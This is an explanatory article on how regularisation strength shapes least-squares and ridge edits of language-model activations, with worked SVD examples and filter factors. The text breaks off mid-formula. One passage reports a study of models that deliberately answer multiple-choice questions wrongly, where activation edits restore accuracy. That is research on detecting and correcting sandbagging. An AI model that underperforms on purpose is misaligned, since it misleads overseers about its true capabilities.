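# Regularisation strength in linear edits of neural activations

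## Activations, linear edits and least squares

Regularisation is a way to get a single, stable answer to a mathematical problem that has too many answers, or whose answer changes greatly when the data change slightly. Researchers face such a problem when they try to change what a language model does by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They often calculate the edit by least squares, the standard method for equations with no exact solution, and add a penalty that keeps the solution small. The weight on that penalty is the regularisation strength, λ. A poor choice of λ can ruin the model's text or leave it unchanged.

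### What an activation is

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network holds a vector of numbers called the activation, h. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early model that researchers still use for exact calculations, and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B.

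A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It adds to it, twice. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets out the step in a form that amounts to

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where ℓ numbers the layers, attention is the part that brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The running total is the residual stream, an idea that a course page from Bau Lab traces to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, a fixed unembedding matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities of the next token. For anyone who wants to edit the model, the additions matter: a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 stays in the sum that every later layer receives, unless some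 later layer happens to cancel it.

One reason to edit activations is to steer a model's behaviour without retraining it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes two prompts, one for a property the text should have (such as love) and one for its opposite, and adds the difference between their activations to the model's own activations as it generates text.

The other reason to edit activations is to test whether the model uses a piece of information. A classifier may be able to tell from h which language a sentence is in even if the model's later layers ignore what the classifier picked up. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore pushes the activation along the language direction and, in a separate test, removes its component along that direction. It also compares the push with random vectors of the same length, to distinguish a specific effect from general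 disturbance. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a classifier detected hallucination from activations, but pushing the activation along the classifier's direction, by up to three standard deviations either way, did not correct the model. The paper tested this at only one layer and one position, and limits its claim to that setting.

### Three linear edits

A linear edit changes h by a linear or affine formula (affine means linear plus a constant). The simplest adds a vector:

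h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α, the steering strength, sets how far to move along it. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this update as the common core of the most widely used steering methods. The vector v is often a difference in means, which is the average activation on responses that show some behaviour minus the average on responses that do not. A plain difference in means has no λ because computing it does not involve solving equations.

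A fitted map does more. It replaces the activation with

h′ = Mh + b

where M is a square matrix and b a constant vector. The change this makes, Mh + b − h, depends on h, so different tokens get different pushes. A post on the forum LessWrong, *iterative matrix steering forcing llms to rationalize*, builds such a map by running paired prompts through a model (statements that the Moon is rock and statements that it is cheese, for instance), collecting both sets of activations, and fitting M and b by regression from one set to the other.

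The remaining edit starts from the result. Suppose a matrix A, a readout map, predicts some later quantity from the activation. Adding δ to h changes the prediction by Aδ. A researcher who wants the change t then solves

Aδ = t

for δ and puts h + δ in place of h. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did this with facts. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model GPT-J continues with "trumpet". The researchers took the final-layer state that leads to "trumpet" and the one that leads to "guitar" (from a prompt about Cat Stevens), set t to the difference, and solved for the change to the activation at "Miles Davis" that should produce it. After the edit GPT-J wrote "guitar live with his band".

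### Where the readout map comes from

A linear probe is a readout map with a single row. It computes a score, wᵀh + c, and researchers choose the weights w and the constant c on labelled activations so that the score separates the classes. To raise the score by t, an edit has to satisfy one equation, wᵀδ = t, and the shortest edit that does so points along w:

δ = t w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) applies essentially this formula at each step of generation. If a linear score has dropped below a threshold, the edit lifts it back to the threshold. If the score is already high enough, the edit is zero.

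Bigger readout maps usually come from a Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of some later quantity with respect to the entries of h. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. The layers above the edit compute a curved function F, and the Jacobian J is its straight-line approximation near a given activation:

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ

So J can serve as A. Wang and Zhao's group also use the Jacobian to map a final-layer probe to an earlier layer. Multiplying the probe by the transposed Jacobian gives the direction at the earlier layer along which the probe's score increases fastest.

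The approximation is local, which limits the methods built on it. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs a modified Jacobian that reproduces a model's output at a given input with a relative error of about one in a million, but every input sequence needs its own matrix. To get one map for many inputs, researchers average over examples. Hernandez's group averaged over eight examples of a relation such as "plays the instrument", and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages over a thousand prompts and over token positions. Sometimes no good single map exists. Of the 47 relations in the 2023 experiments, just under half had an affine map that matched the model for most subjects, and for the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time.

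Another approach is regression. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes the tuned lens as learning an affine map from one layer's activations to the final layer's. Such a map captures correlations in the data, which may differ from the effects of changing h.

Layer normalisation is a further reason why a linear readout map can mismatch the network. The network rescales the activation before an attention or MLP block, and again before the unembedding. The original version of layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned scales and offsets. Doubling every entry of h therefore leaves the block's input essentially unchanged, whereas a linear readout map predicts that the output doubles. Hernandez and colleagues give this as one reason why their Jacobians could get the direction of a change right but its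 size wrong. For the four relations where they report a comparison, the model's output changed by between 2.5 and 4.3 times as much as the averaged Jacobian predicted. They multiplied the map by 2.25 to predict GPT-J's answers. To be consistent, they would have had to divide δ by the same factor when making edits, but they did not because the larger edits worked better.

### Least squares by hand

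Activations have thousands of entries, but an example with two is enough to show that Aδ = t may have no solution. If both rows of the readout map A are (1, 1), an edit δ = (δ₁, δ₂) produces two equal outputs, each δ₁ + δ₂. No edit can therefore produce the wanted change t = (2.1, 1.9), whose entries differ.

Least squares accepts the smallest total squared error instead. Write s for δ₁ + δ₂. The error is

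(s − 2.1)² + (s − 1.9)²

and its derivative is zero at s = 2, where an error of 0.02 remains. This settles the sum and nothing else. The edits (1, 1), (2, 0) and (50, −48) fit equally well, though a model would respond to them very differently. The usual tie-break is to take the shortest, which is (1, 1).

The singular value decomposition (SVD) shows where the freedom comes from. It writes any matrix as A = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length one; the columns of U are the matching output directions u₁, u₂; and Σ is a diagonal matrix that holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂, which are never negative. Together they satisfy

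A vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ

The matrix maps each input singular direction to the matching output direction and scales it by its singular value. In the example, (1, 1)/√2 comes out twice as long, so σ₁ = 2. The perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 maps to zero, so σ₂ = 0, and adding any amount of it to an edit doesn't change the prediction.

The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, A†, gives the shortest least-squares solution, A†t. For each nonzero σᵢ, it divides the component of t along uᵢ by σᵢ and multiplies vᵢ by the result. It then sums these vectors, leaving out any direction where σᵢ is zero. Here the component of t along u₁ is 4/√2. Dividing by σ₁ = 2 gives 2/√2, and multiplying v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 by this gives the edit (1, 1), as before.

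Researchers use the pseudoinverse to decompose vectors as well as to solve for edits. *Verbalizable Representations* uses it to compute an activation's coordinates along two concept vectors, then swaps those coordinates and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping the coordinates for "Soccer" and "Rugby" changed the sport that the model reported having thought of. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) uses the pseudoinverse to remove from one steering vector the part that two others can account for, which is equivalent to taking the residual of an ordinary regression.

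Matrices estimated from real activations seldom have singular values of exactly zero. Change the two rows in the example to (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01). The special directions stay the same and the singular values are now 2 and 0.02. The matrix has an ordinary inverse, so Aδ = t has exactly one solution:

δ = (6, −4)

The edit (6, −4) fits both outputs exactly, since 1.01 × 6 − 0.99 × 4 = 2.1 and 0.99 × 6 − 1.01 × 4 = 1.9, but it is about five times as long as (1, 1). Nearly all the extra length lies along (1, −1), where the formula divides by 0.02 to remove a mismatch of 0.1 in each output. If that mismatch was measurement noise, most of the edit is also noise.

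One remedy is to treat small singular values as zero. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), which fits regressions on activations, discards every singular value at or below a chosen fraction of the largest. In the example, a fraction of 5% removes the second direction and returns the edit to (1, 1).

### The ridge objective and the rule about λ

The other common remedy is ridge, also called Tikhonov regularisation. Instead of minimising the error alone, it minimises

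‖Aδ − t‖² + λ‖δ‖²

over all edits δ. For any λ above zero there is exactly one minimiser:

δ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀt

where I is the identity matrix. Moroncelli, Leanza and Roveda (2026), in *Spectral Steering*, solve this problem, with a Jacobian as A, to edit the output of diffusion models that generate images, sound and movement. What λ does to each singular direction comes down to a single fraction, its filter factor. For a one-row probe the solution is t w / (‖w‖² + λ), which differs from the earlier formula only by the λ in the denominator. The hallucination method described above has just such a term, fixed at 0.000001 to keep the division safe.

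For a fitted map, the ridge problem has a different unknown. Given pairs of activations xᵢ and yᵢ, the researcher minimises

Σᵢ ‖Mxᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + λ‖M‖²

over M and b, where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The penalty now falls on the map, and a small map need not mean a small change to the activation.

From here on, λ is the regularisation strength and α is the steering strength, though the notation varies between papers. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) uses λ for the steering multiplier, *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses λ for both the steering scale and a ridge penalty, and Wang and colleagues use α for the regularisation term.

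People who compute edits this way often assume that too little regularisation gives incoherent text and too much gives no effect. The two-entry example makes this plausible, since a tiny λ leaves the edit close to (6, −4) and an enormous λ shrinks it towards zero. A similar rule applies in reverse to the steering strength α, which is a separate setting. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) warns that too small an α fails to change behaviour and too large an α degrades performance.

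Published results contradict the rule about λ at both high and low values. The LessWrong post reports that with λ above 1,500 the text stayed fluent and the model still said that the Moon was cheese, so the edit clearly had an effect. This is informal evidence from one author's account of a small model. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tested four regularisation settings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for a steering correction that inverts a matrix, and got its best result with no regularisation. Whether the rule applies depends on what the penalty shrinks, how small the smallest singular values are, how much error t contains, and whether anyone rescales the edit after solving for it.

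## Why finding an activation edit is an ill-posed problem

Whether an edit needs a penalty, and how large a one, depends on what is wrong with the equations. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave the standard checklist in the early twentieth century. A problem is well-posed if

- a solution exists,
- there is only one solution, and
- the solution depends continuously on the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution.

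A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Activation editing can fail all of them, for different reasons and with different consequences.

### How editing breaks each condition

An activation edit may have no exact solution when a researcher asks for more changes than the activation has numbers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For each of the model's 32 layers, the Hugging Face file set *jspace-lenses* supplies an averaged Jacobian, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that maps an activation to the final layer. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives a readout map with one row per token (leaving normalisation aside). Specifying a change in every token's score therefore gives about 128,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns, and almost no such list of changes is achievable. Least squares always has a solution, because some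 edit always has the smallest squared error.

With a single probe, the problem is ill-posed because the solution is not unique. The equation wᵀδ = t is one condition on 4,096 unknowns, so adding any vector perpendicular to w to one solution gives another.

Reading an activation poses the same difficulty. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) assigns each token a lens vector, the direction in activation space that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. There are more tokens than dimensions, so many different sums of lens vectors give the same activation. The researchers choose among them by allowing only a few lens vectors, typically no more than 25, and no negative weights. They find the combination with a greedy search, which they warn can pick a word related to a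 concept that is still forming and reach the concept itself only a few layers later.

For continuity, take the readout map with two rows of (1, 1) again and perturb the rows to (1 + ε, 1 − ε) and (1 − ε, 1 + ε). With the wanted change t = (2.1, 1.9), the solution is

δ = (1 + 0.05/ε, 1 − 0.05/ε)

At ε = 0.01, the edit is (6, −4). At ε = 0.001 it is (51, −49), and at ε = −0.001 it is (−49, 51). At ε = 0, the pseudoinverse gives (1, 1). Two readout maps whose entries differ by 0.002 can therefore give almost opposite edits, each about 50 times as long as (1, 1). Researchers estimate readout maps from a finite sample of prompts, so the entries always have some error.

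### Underdetermined and ill-conditioned problems

Strictly speaking, the last example fails Hadamard's third condition only at ε = 0. For any other fixed ε the matrix has an inverse, and a small enough error in t makes only a small error in δ, though the error in t may have to be very small. The usual measure of this sensitivity is the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is the most by which a relative error in t can grow in δ. At ε = 0.01 the condition number is 2/0.02 = 100, so an error of 1% in t can change the edit by as much as the edit's own length. Such a matrix is ill-conditioned, but people often call the problem ill-posed because in practice it behaves like an ill-posed problem.

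An underdetermined problem has fewer independent equations than unknowns, but it can still be stable. The shortest edit for one probe, t w/‖w‖², changes by 1% when t changes by 1%. The only nonzero singular value of the probe's equation is ‖w‖, so calculating the edit doesn't involve dividing by a small number unless the probe's weights are tiny. The ridge penalty is needed here only to select one of the many possible edits, and a very small λ is enough because the ridge solution approaches the shortest edit as λ approaches zero. The shortest edit may still be a bad choice, because it could produce an activation unlike anything the model normally computes. No value of λ can fix this, since λ changes only how far the edit goes along w.

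An edit problem with only two probes can be both underdetermined and ill-conditioned. Suppose both probes have length 1, they point 10 degrees apart, and the aim is to raise the first score by 1 without changing the second. With two equations in 4,096 unknowns, the problem is underdetermined. The shortest edit has length 1/sin 10°, or 5.76, whereas an edit of length 1 would be enough if the second score were allowed to change. The edit has to be longer because it must be perpendicular to the second probe, which makes it nearly perpendicular to the first. If the probes are 1 degree apart, its length is 57.3. The singular values therefore matter as well as the number of equations and unknowns, even when there are thousands of spare dimensions.

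### Inverting, fitting and whitening

The mix of these faults depends on what the researcher is solving for. When the unknown is the edit δ and the readout map is a square Jacobian, as in the edit that replaced Miles Davis's trumpet with a guitar, there are as many equations as unknowns, and any fault comes from the Jacobian's singular values.

The severity of this problem can depend strongly on the layer, as the lens vectors illustrate. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the full set of lens vectors typically spans the whole activation space, so formally the readout map misses no direction. In roughly the first third of the layers, however, most of the variation among the vectors lies in a small subspace, and the remaining directions are weak directions. In later layers, the vectors spread out over most of the space. A full inverse would therefore divide by much smaller numbers, relative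 to the largest, in an early layer than in the middle of the network.

With a map fitted from paired activations, the trouble is usually a shortage of examples. Say a researcher fits Mx + b to 500 pairs of activations, x and y, with 4,096 entries each. Every row of M is a separate regression:

- unknowns per row: 4,096 weights and 1 constant, 4,097 in all
- equations per row: 500
- left undetermined per row: at least 3,597

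The 500 pairs leave about 14.7 million of the map's 16.8 million numbers undetermined across its 4,096 rows. Unless the examples are linearly dependent, some map fits all the pairs exactly, including their noise, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the map is good.

Maps that fit the training pairs equally well can treat a new activation very differently. Once the constant accounts for the average, 500 examples vary in at most 499 directions, and part of a new activation may lie outside them. The exact-fitting M with the smallest entries erases that part. If the researcher instead fits the change from x to y, again with the smallest entries, and adds the predicted change to the activation, that part stays unchanged. Both procedures reproduce every training pair. Collecting 5,000 pairs would normally provide enough equations, but activations may still vary so little along some directions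 that the regression has to estimate the weights for those directions from noise.

The same counting argument applies to methods that multiply a difference in means by an inverse covariance matrix, a step known as whitening. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 activations has at most 499 nonzero singular values, so in 4,096 dimensions it has no inverse.

### Swapping two concepts

An edit can contain an ill-conditioned matrix without being dangerous. The swap that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 report "Rugby" instead of "Soccer" is an example, at least under one condition.

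Let p be the lens vector of the concept to take out, q the lens vector of the concept to put in, and V the matrix with columns p and q. The method reads two coordinates, exchanges them and writes the difference back:

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(c̃ − c)

where c = (c₁, c₂) and c̃ = (c₂, c₁). *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, explains the pseudoinverse by the fact that lens vectors need not be perpendicular. If they overlap, plain dot products would count the shared part twice. The pseudoinverse in this formula has no λ in it.

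The part of h that lies in the plane of p and q is c₁p + c₂q. It helps to rewrite this as

½(c₁ + c₂)(p + q) + ½(c₁ − c₂)(p − q)

Exchanging c₁ and c₂ leaves the first term alone and reverses the sign of the second. If p and q have equal lengths, then p + q and p − q are perpendicular, because their dot product is ‖p‖² − ‖q‖² = 0. An operation that reverses one direction and keeps everything perpendicular to it is a reflection. With e for the vector of length 1 along p − q, the whole procedure reduces to

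h′ = h − 2(h·e)e

The activation keeps its length exactly, and the edit can never be longer than twice the activation, however close together p and q are.

The coordinates have no such limit. If an activation's component along e is 1, and the lens vectors have length 1 and are 10 degrees apart, the component contributes 5.74 to one coordinate and −5.74 to the other. At 1 degree apart, it contributes 57.3 and −57.3. The edit has length 2 in both cases, because V multiplies the coordinates by the same small singular value that V† divided them by.

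That cancellation depends on p and q having equal lengths. If p has length 1, q has length 2 and the angle between them is 10 degrees, then p + q and p − q lie along lines only 13 degrees apart. Writing an ordinary vector as a sum of components along two directions this close can require large components that nearly cancel, and if one is reversed, they no longer do. The table gives the condition number of V and the largest factor by which a swap can lengthen the part of an activation that lies in the plane.

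| Lengths of p and q | Angle | Condition number of V | Largest magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10° | 11.4 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1° | 115 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 10° | 14.3 | 8.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 1° | 143 | 86 |

Here, a matrix with a condition number of 115 gives a harmless edit, while a matrix with a condition number of 14 gives a potentially harmful edit. These are worst cases, and an activation with only a small component in the vulnerable direction would change much less.

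It is less clear whether real lens vectors have equal lengths. The formula in *Verbalizable Representations* does not require it, although the paper describes the Soccer swap as adding an "equal-magnitude" projection, which would be consistent with equal lengths. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, it is plausible that English tokens have somewhat longer unembedding vectors than tokens in other languages, and the lens vectors derive from the unembedding vectors. Rescaling both lens vectors to length 1 before the swap would guarantee the bound.

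The bound limits the size of the edit, but its direction can still be wrong. At 10 degrees, p − q has a length of only 0.17, so an error of length 0.05 in p, at right angles to the plane, turns the edit by about 16 degrees. If p and q coincide, the two coordinates are equal and the swap does nothing, but the slightest separation produces a full reflection. Hadamard's third condition therefore still fails, although the jump is bounded. According to the review, errors in lens vectors are likely to do more harm in editing than in reading, partly because removing an imperfect vector removes only some of the concept, and researchers who compensate with a stronger edit also amplify the error.

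### What the swaps did

Gurnee's group tested the swap by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories and then name it. They swapped in another item from the same category that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers, and counted the swap as a success if the new item reached the top five. Swaps between lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials.

The researchers then repeated the test with concept vectors obtained without the lens. They computed each vector as a difference in means, taking the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" some concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens-vector part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they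 also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, the success rate for the remainder fell to zero.

Every perturbation had the same magnitude after rescaling, so the gap reflects direction, not size. This matters for uniqueness because a penalty on ‖δ‖² treats every direction equally, while the model's answer here depended overwhelmingly on a small part of the concept vector. The result provides little evidence about stability, because the rescaling overrides whatever size the pseudoinverse would have produced. The gap is also partly a consequence of the method, since the lens vectors come from the effects of activations on output.

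That last objection applies less to a test in which the model does not state its intermediate steps. The model answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and 6 after an edit replaces "spider" with "ant". On 90 such prompts, edits using raw lens vectors redirected the answer in 60% of trials. Edits using the lens-space part of an independently built probe did so in 61%, and edits using the rest of the probe did so in 28%. The rest of the probe mattered more here than in the naming task, although its success rate dropped to 6% when the researchers held the lens coordinates fixed.

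The reflection formula may also explain why some swaps fail. The edit is twice the component of h along e, so a swap barely changes an activation that contains little of either concept. In a test of 192 swaps, such as France for China in questions about capitals and languages, the correct new answer ranked first in 76. Failures were concentrated where the original concept's lens vector had a low cosine similarity with the activation. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases, and number-word swaps never worked. To explain the number-word failures, the group suggests that the model may handle small integers outside the lens space or may represent them along directions that the lens vectors for number tokens do not match.

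Doubling the edit raised the total from 76 to 101. When the vectors have equal length, doubling the edit turns a component of 1 along e into −3, so the edit is no longer a reflection and the activation grows.

Overlap between concepts causes a different kind of failure. *JLence*, one person's reproduction on small open models, applied the France-to-China swap to prompts about Germany as a check. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer about Germany's capital did not change. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008, and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the answer changed from "Berlin" to "Beijing". The reproduction attributes this to correlated directions for European countries. If the lens vector for Germany overlaps more with the one for France than with the one for China, an activation about Germany has a component along p − q,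 and the swap reverses that component too. The evidence is weak because it comes from a few prompts in an informal project, but the failure follows from the geometry and is unrelated to an unstable inverse.

### Where a penalty on the inverse makes sense

Gurnee's group does regularise an inverse in an appendix, for a method that finds directions for words of several tokens, such as "blackmail". They average the activations at the end of passages that lead up to a word w and compute

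(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is that average, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The singular values of Σ are the variances of the activations along its special directions, and adding λI raises each of them by λ, so none is zero. The paper describes λ only as "a small ridge term". With about 12,700 words and a few hundred passages for each, the group had far more examples than dimensions, so the term most likely guards against small variances and not against missing ones.

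In this method, the output of the inverse is itself the edit direction. If the formula divides by a tiny variance along some direction, no later step multiplies by that variance again, so any error in μ_w − μ along that direction stays magnified. In the swap, multiplying by V cancels the division by a small singular value, so the edit cannot blow up and a penalty would do more harm than good. For two lens vectors of length 1 that are 10 degrees apart, the square of V's smaller singular value is 0.015. A ridge term of λ = 0.1 in the inverse would multiply the edit by 0.015/(0.015 + 0.1), leaving 13% of the swap.

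## How regularisation acts on each direction of an edit

The 13% in that example is a filter factor, the fraction of the unregularised solution that regularisation leaves in one singular direction. A ridge edit has one filter factor for each direction, and they all depend on the same λ.

### The ridge solution in the singular basis

The singular value decomposition splits the ridge problem into separate problems with one unknown each. Write tᵢ for the component of the wanted change t along the output direction uᵢ, and cᵢ for the amount of the input direction vᵢ in the edit. Because the singular directions are perpendicular, the ridge objective becomes

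Σᵢ [(σᵢcᵢ − tᵢ)² + λcᵢ²]

plus a constant for any part of t that no edit can reach. Each cᵢ appears in only one term. Setting the derivative of that term to zero gives σᵢ(σᵢcᵢ − tᵢ) + λcᵢ = 0, so

cᵢ = tᵢ × σᵢ/(σᵢ² + λ) = (tᵢ/σᵢ) × σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ)

The quotient tᵢ/σᵢ is the pseudoinverse solution, and σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) is the filter factor, fᵢ. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) gives the same formula for ordinary regression, with the data matrix in place of A.

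The filter factor is one half when σᵢ equals √λ, 0.99 when σᵢ is ten times √λ, and 0.01 when σᵢ is a tenth of √λ. This is why *Neuromorphic Computing Based on Parametrically-Driven Oscillators and Frequency Combs* (2026), which fits a ridge readout to a network of oscillators, calls λ a soft threshold on the singular values.

Ridge also limits how much any error in t can grow, which the pseudoinverse does not. The multiplier σ/(σ² + λ) is largest at σ = √λ, where it equals 1/(2√λ). With λ = 0.01, ridge multiplies each component of t by at most five.

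### Three directions worked through

Suppose a readout map has singular values 10, 1 and 0.01, and the desired change has components 10, 1 and 0.1, where the 0.1 is pure error and should have been zero. The correct edit then has one unit of v₁, one unit of v₂ and nothing along the weak direction v₃, so its length is 1.41.

| λ | Along v₁ | Along v₂ | Along v₃ | Length of edit | Distance from correct edit | Sum of filter factors |
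|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10.10 | 10.00 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.099 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.01 |

With no penalty, the formula divides the error of 0.1 by the singular value 0.01, and the resulting 10 accounts for 98% of the edit's squared length. A λ of 0.01 cuts that contribution from 10 to 0.1 and shrinks the component along v₂ by only 1%. Between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the edit stays within 0.1 of the correct one. This plateau exists because the squared singular value of the direction that holds the error (0.0001) is much smaller than that of the weakest direction the edit needs (1). At λ = 1, the component along v₂ is half its correct size.

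The penalty also changes the edit's direction. At λ = 100, the edit points almost exactly along v₁, about 44 degrees from the correct direction, so increasing the steering strength α would not recover the correct edit.

*Neuromorphic Computing* calls the sum of the filter factors the effective number of parameters. It works like a rank, except that it can be fractional. On the plateau it equals 2, the number of directions that carry signal.

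The plateau disappears if signal and error share a direction. Suppose the correct edit also includes one unit of v₃, so that the correct third component of t is 0.01, and the measured value is 0.1 too high or too low. The filter factor for v₃ multiplies both signal and error. At λ = 0.01, about 1% of each remains. At λ = 0.000001, about 99% remains, which leaves an error of 9.9 in the edit. No λ brings the root-mean-square distance from the correct edit below 0.99, whereas the best λ, about 0.03, reduced it to 0.04 when v₃ contained only error.

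### Ridge compared with truncation

A truncated pseudoinverse has filter factors of one for the directions it keeps and zero for the rest. In the original example, keeping two directions gives the correct edit exactly, which no value of λ does. Keeping all three includes the whole error, and keeping only v₁ loses half of the edit's squared length.

Truncation works so well here because a clear gap in the singular values shows where to cut. *The Image Deblurring Problem* (2022) notes that in typical ill-posed problems the singular values decrease towards zero without a gap. A hard cut can then make the edit change abruptly. Suppose a researcher discards singular values below 0.05, and one estimate moves from 0.051 to 0.049 when a few prompts change. The multiplier for that direction drops from 19.6 to zero. Ridge with λ = 0.0025, which also puts the soft threshold at 0.05, multiplies by 10.0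 in both cases.

The most direct comparison of a full and a truncated inverse for activation edits comes from Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*. They worked with models that deliberately answer multiple-choice questions wrongly because of a prompt or fine-tuning. Given the correct answers to a few questions, they looked for one vector that would raise the correct answer's score above the others when added to the activation for every question. Forty questions with four options each give 160 equations, in 3,584 unknowns for the Qwen model. The researchers solved a linearised version in 40 small steps, recomputing the Jacobian at each step. They then built an edit from the resulting vector and tested it on new questions.

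| Directions kept | Accuracy on the 40 labelled questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 160 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Top 5 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

These are averages over six models, whose accuracy on new questions before the edit was 0.05. The full inverse almost always hit its targets on the labelled questions, but the edit transferred less well to new ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that the weak directions reflect quirks of the labelled questions. Such quirks would affect an edit meant for new questions in the same way as measurement error. The result is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, because the experiment did not examine the weak directions separately.

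Truncation beat the full inverse in 16 of 18 comparisons across models and numbers of labelled questions. The exceptions came from the fine-tuned Qwen model, where some of the directions beyond the strongest few evidently mattered. With ten labelled questions on this model, the full inverse reached 0.78, truncating to five directions reached 0.61, and an automatic rule that kept fewer than five reached only 0.10.

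Stopping gradient descent early also regularises an edit, even if the objective contains no penalty and no rank is set. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) defines a general class of filters that includes ridge, truncation and Landweber iteration, which is gradient descent on the squared error. Gradient descent from zero fits the strong directions first, so a short run leaves the weak ones mostly unfitted. In the limit of very small steps, the filter factor after time T is 1 − exp(−σ²T), and the soft threshold lies near σ² = 1/T.

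### Bias and magnified noise

In general, a researcher does not know which part of t is error. Suppose that tᵢ = σᵢaᵢ + eᵢ, where aᵢ is the correct amount of vᵢ and eᵢ is random noise with mean zero and variance ν². The unregularised edit then contains aᵢ + eᵢ/σᵢ, the correct amount plus noise divided by the singular value, as *On the filtering effect of iterative regularization algorithms for linear least-squares problems* (2013) sets out. Multiplying by the filter factor and subtracting aᵢ leaves an error whose expected square is

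(1 − fᵢ)²aᵢ² + fᵢ²ν²/σᵢ²

The term (1 − fᵢ)²aᵢ² is the squared bias, which comes from signal that the penalty removed. The term fᵢ²ν²/σᵢ² is the magnified noise that remains. Raising λ lowers every fᵢ, which increases the bias and reduces the noise. Vasilaky and Vasilaky (2026) show in *Spectral Regularization Beyond Ridge Regression* that summing these terms over all directions gives the exact expected squared error of a ridge solution when the matrix is correct and the noise is independent with equal variance in every measurement. A Jacobian averaged over prompts does not meet the first condition, so for activation edits the formula omits the error caused by inaccuracies in A and by the network's curvature.

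The readout map multiplies each component of the edit by σᵢ, so both terms gain a factor of σᵢ² in the error of the edit's predicted effect, Aδ. The noise term becomes fᵢ²ν², which is never larger than the original noise. In the three-direction example at λ = 0, the error is 10 in the edit but only 0.1 in its predicted effect.

The best λ for prediction can therefore differ from the best λ for editing. Each equals ν² divided by a weighted average of the aᵢ². Timmermans and Alvarez derive the weights for prediction, and Vasilaky and Vasilaky derive those for the solution itself. The prediction weights contain an extra factor of σᵢ², so if the signal is concentrated in the strong directions, the λ that predicts best tends to be smaller than the λ that gives the most accurate edit.

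Within a single direction, the filter factor that minimises the expected error is

fᵢ = σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + ν²/aᵢ²)

which is the ridge formula with λ = ν²/aᵢ². One λ is ideal for every direction only if all the aᵢ² are equal. Timmermans and Alvarez illustrate the dependence with a simulation of ten data points in five dimensions, in which the best λ changed according to which direction carried the signal, although the size of the signal and the noise stayed the same.

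The same ratio has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that, before seeing t, a researcher expects each aᵢ to come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². If the noise is also normal, the most probable edit given t is the one that minimises

‖Aδ − t‖²/ν² + ‖δ‖²/τ²

Multiplying through by ν² turns this into the ridge objective with λ = ν²/τ², the noise variance divided by the prior variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the components of the edit are typically around 1, λ should be 0.01, which is on the plateau in the example. Doubling the noise's standard deviation quadruples the right λ.

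A prior with the same variance in every direction is hard to defend for activations, which vary much more along some directions than others. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, estimates earlier activations from later ones and starts from a formula that allows for this:

ΣJᵀ(JΣJᵀ + N)⁻¹

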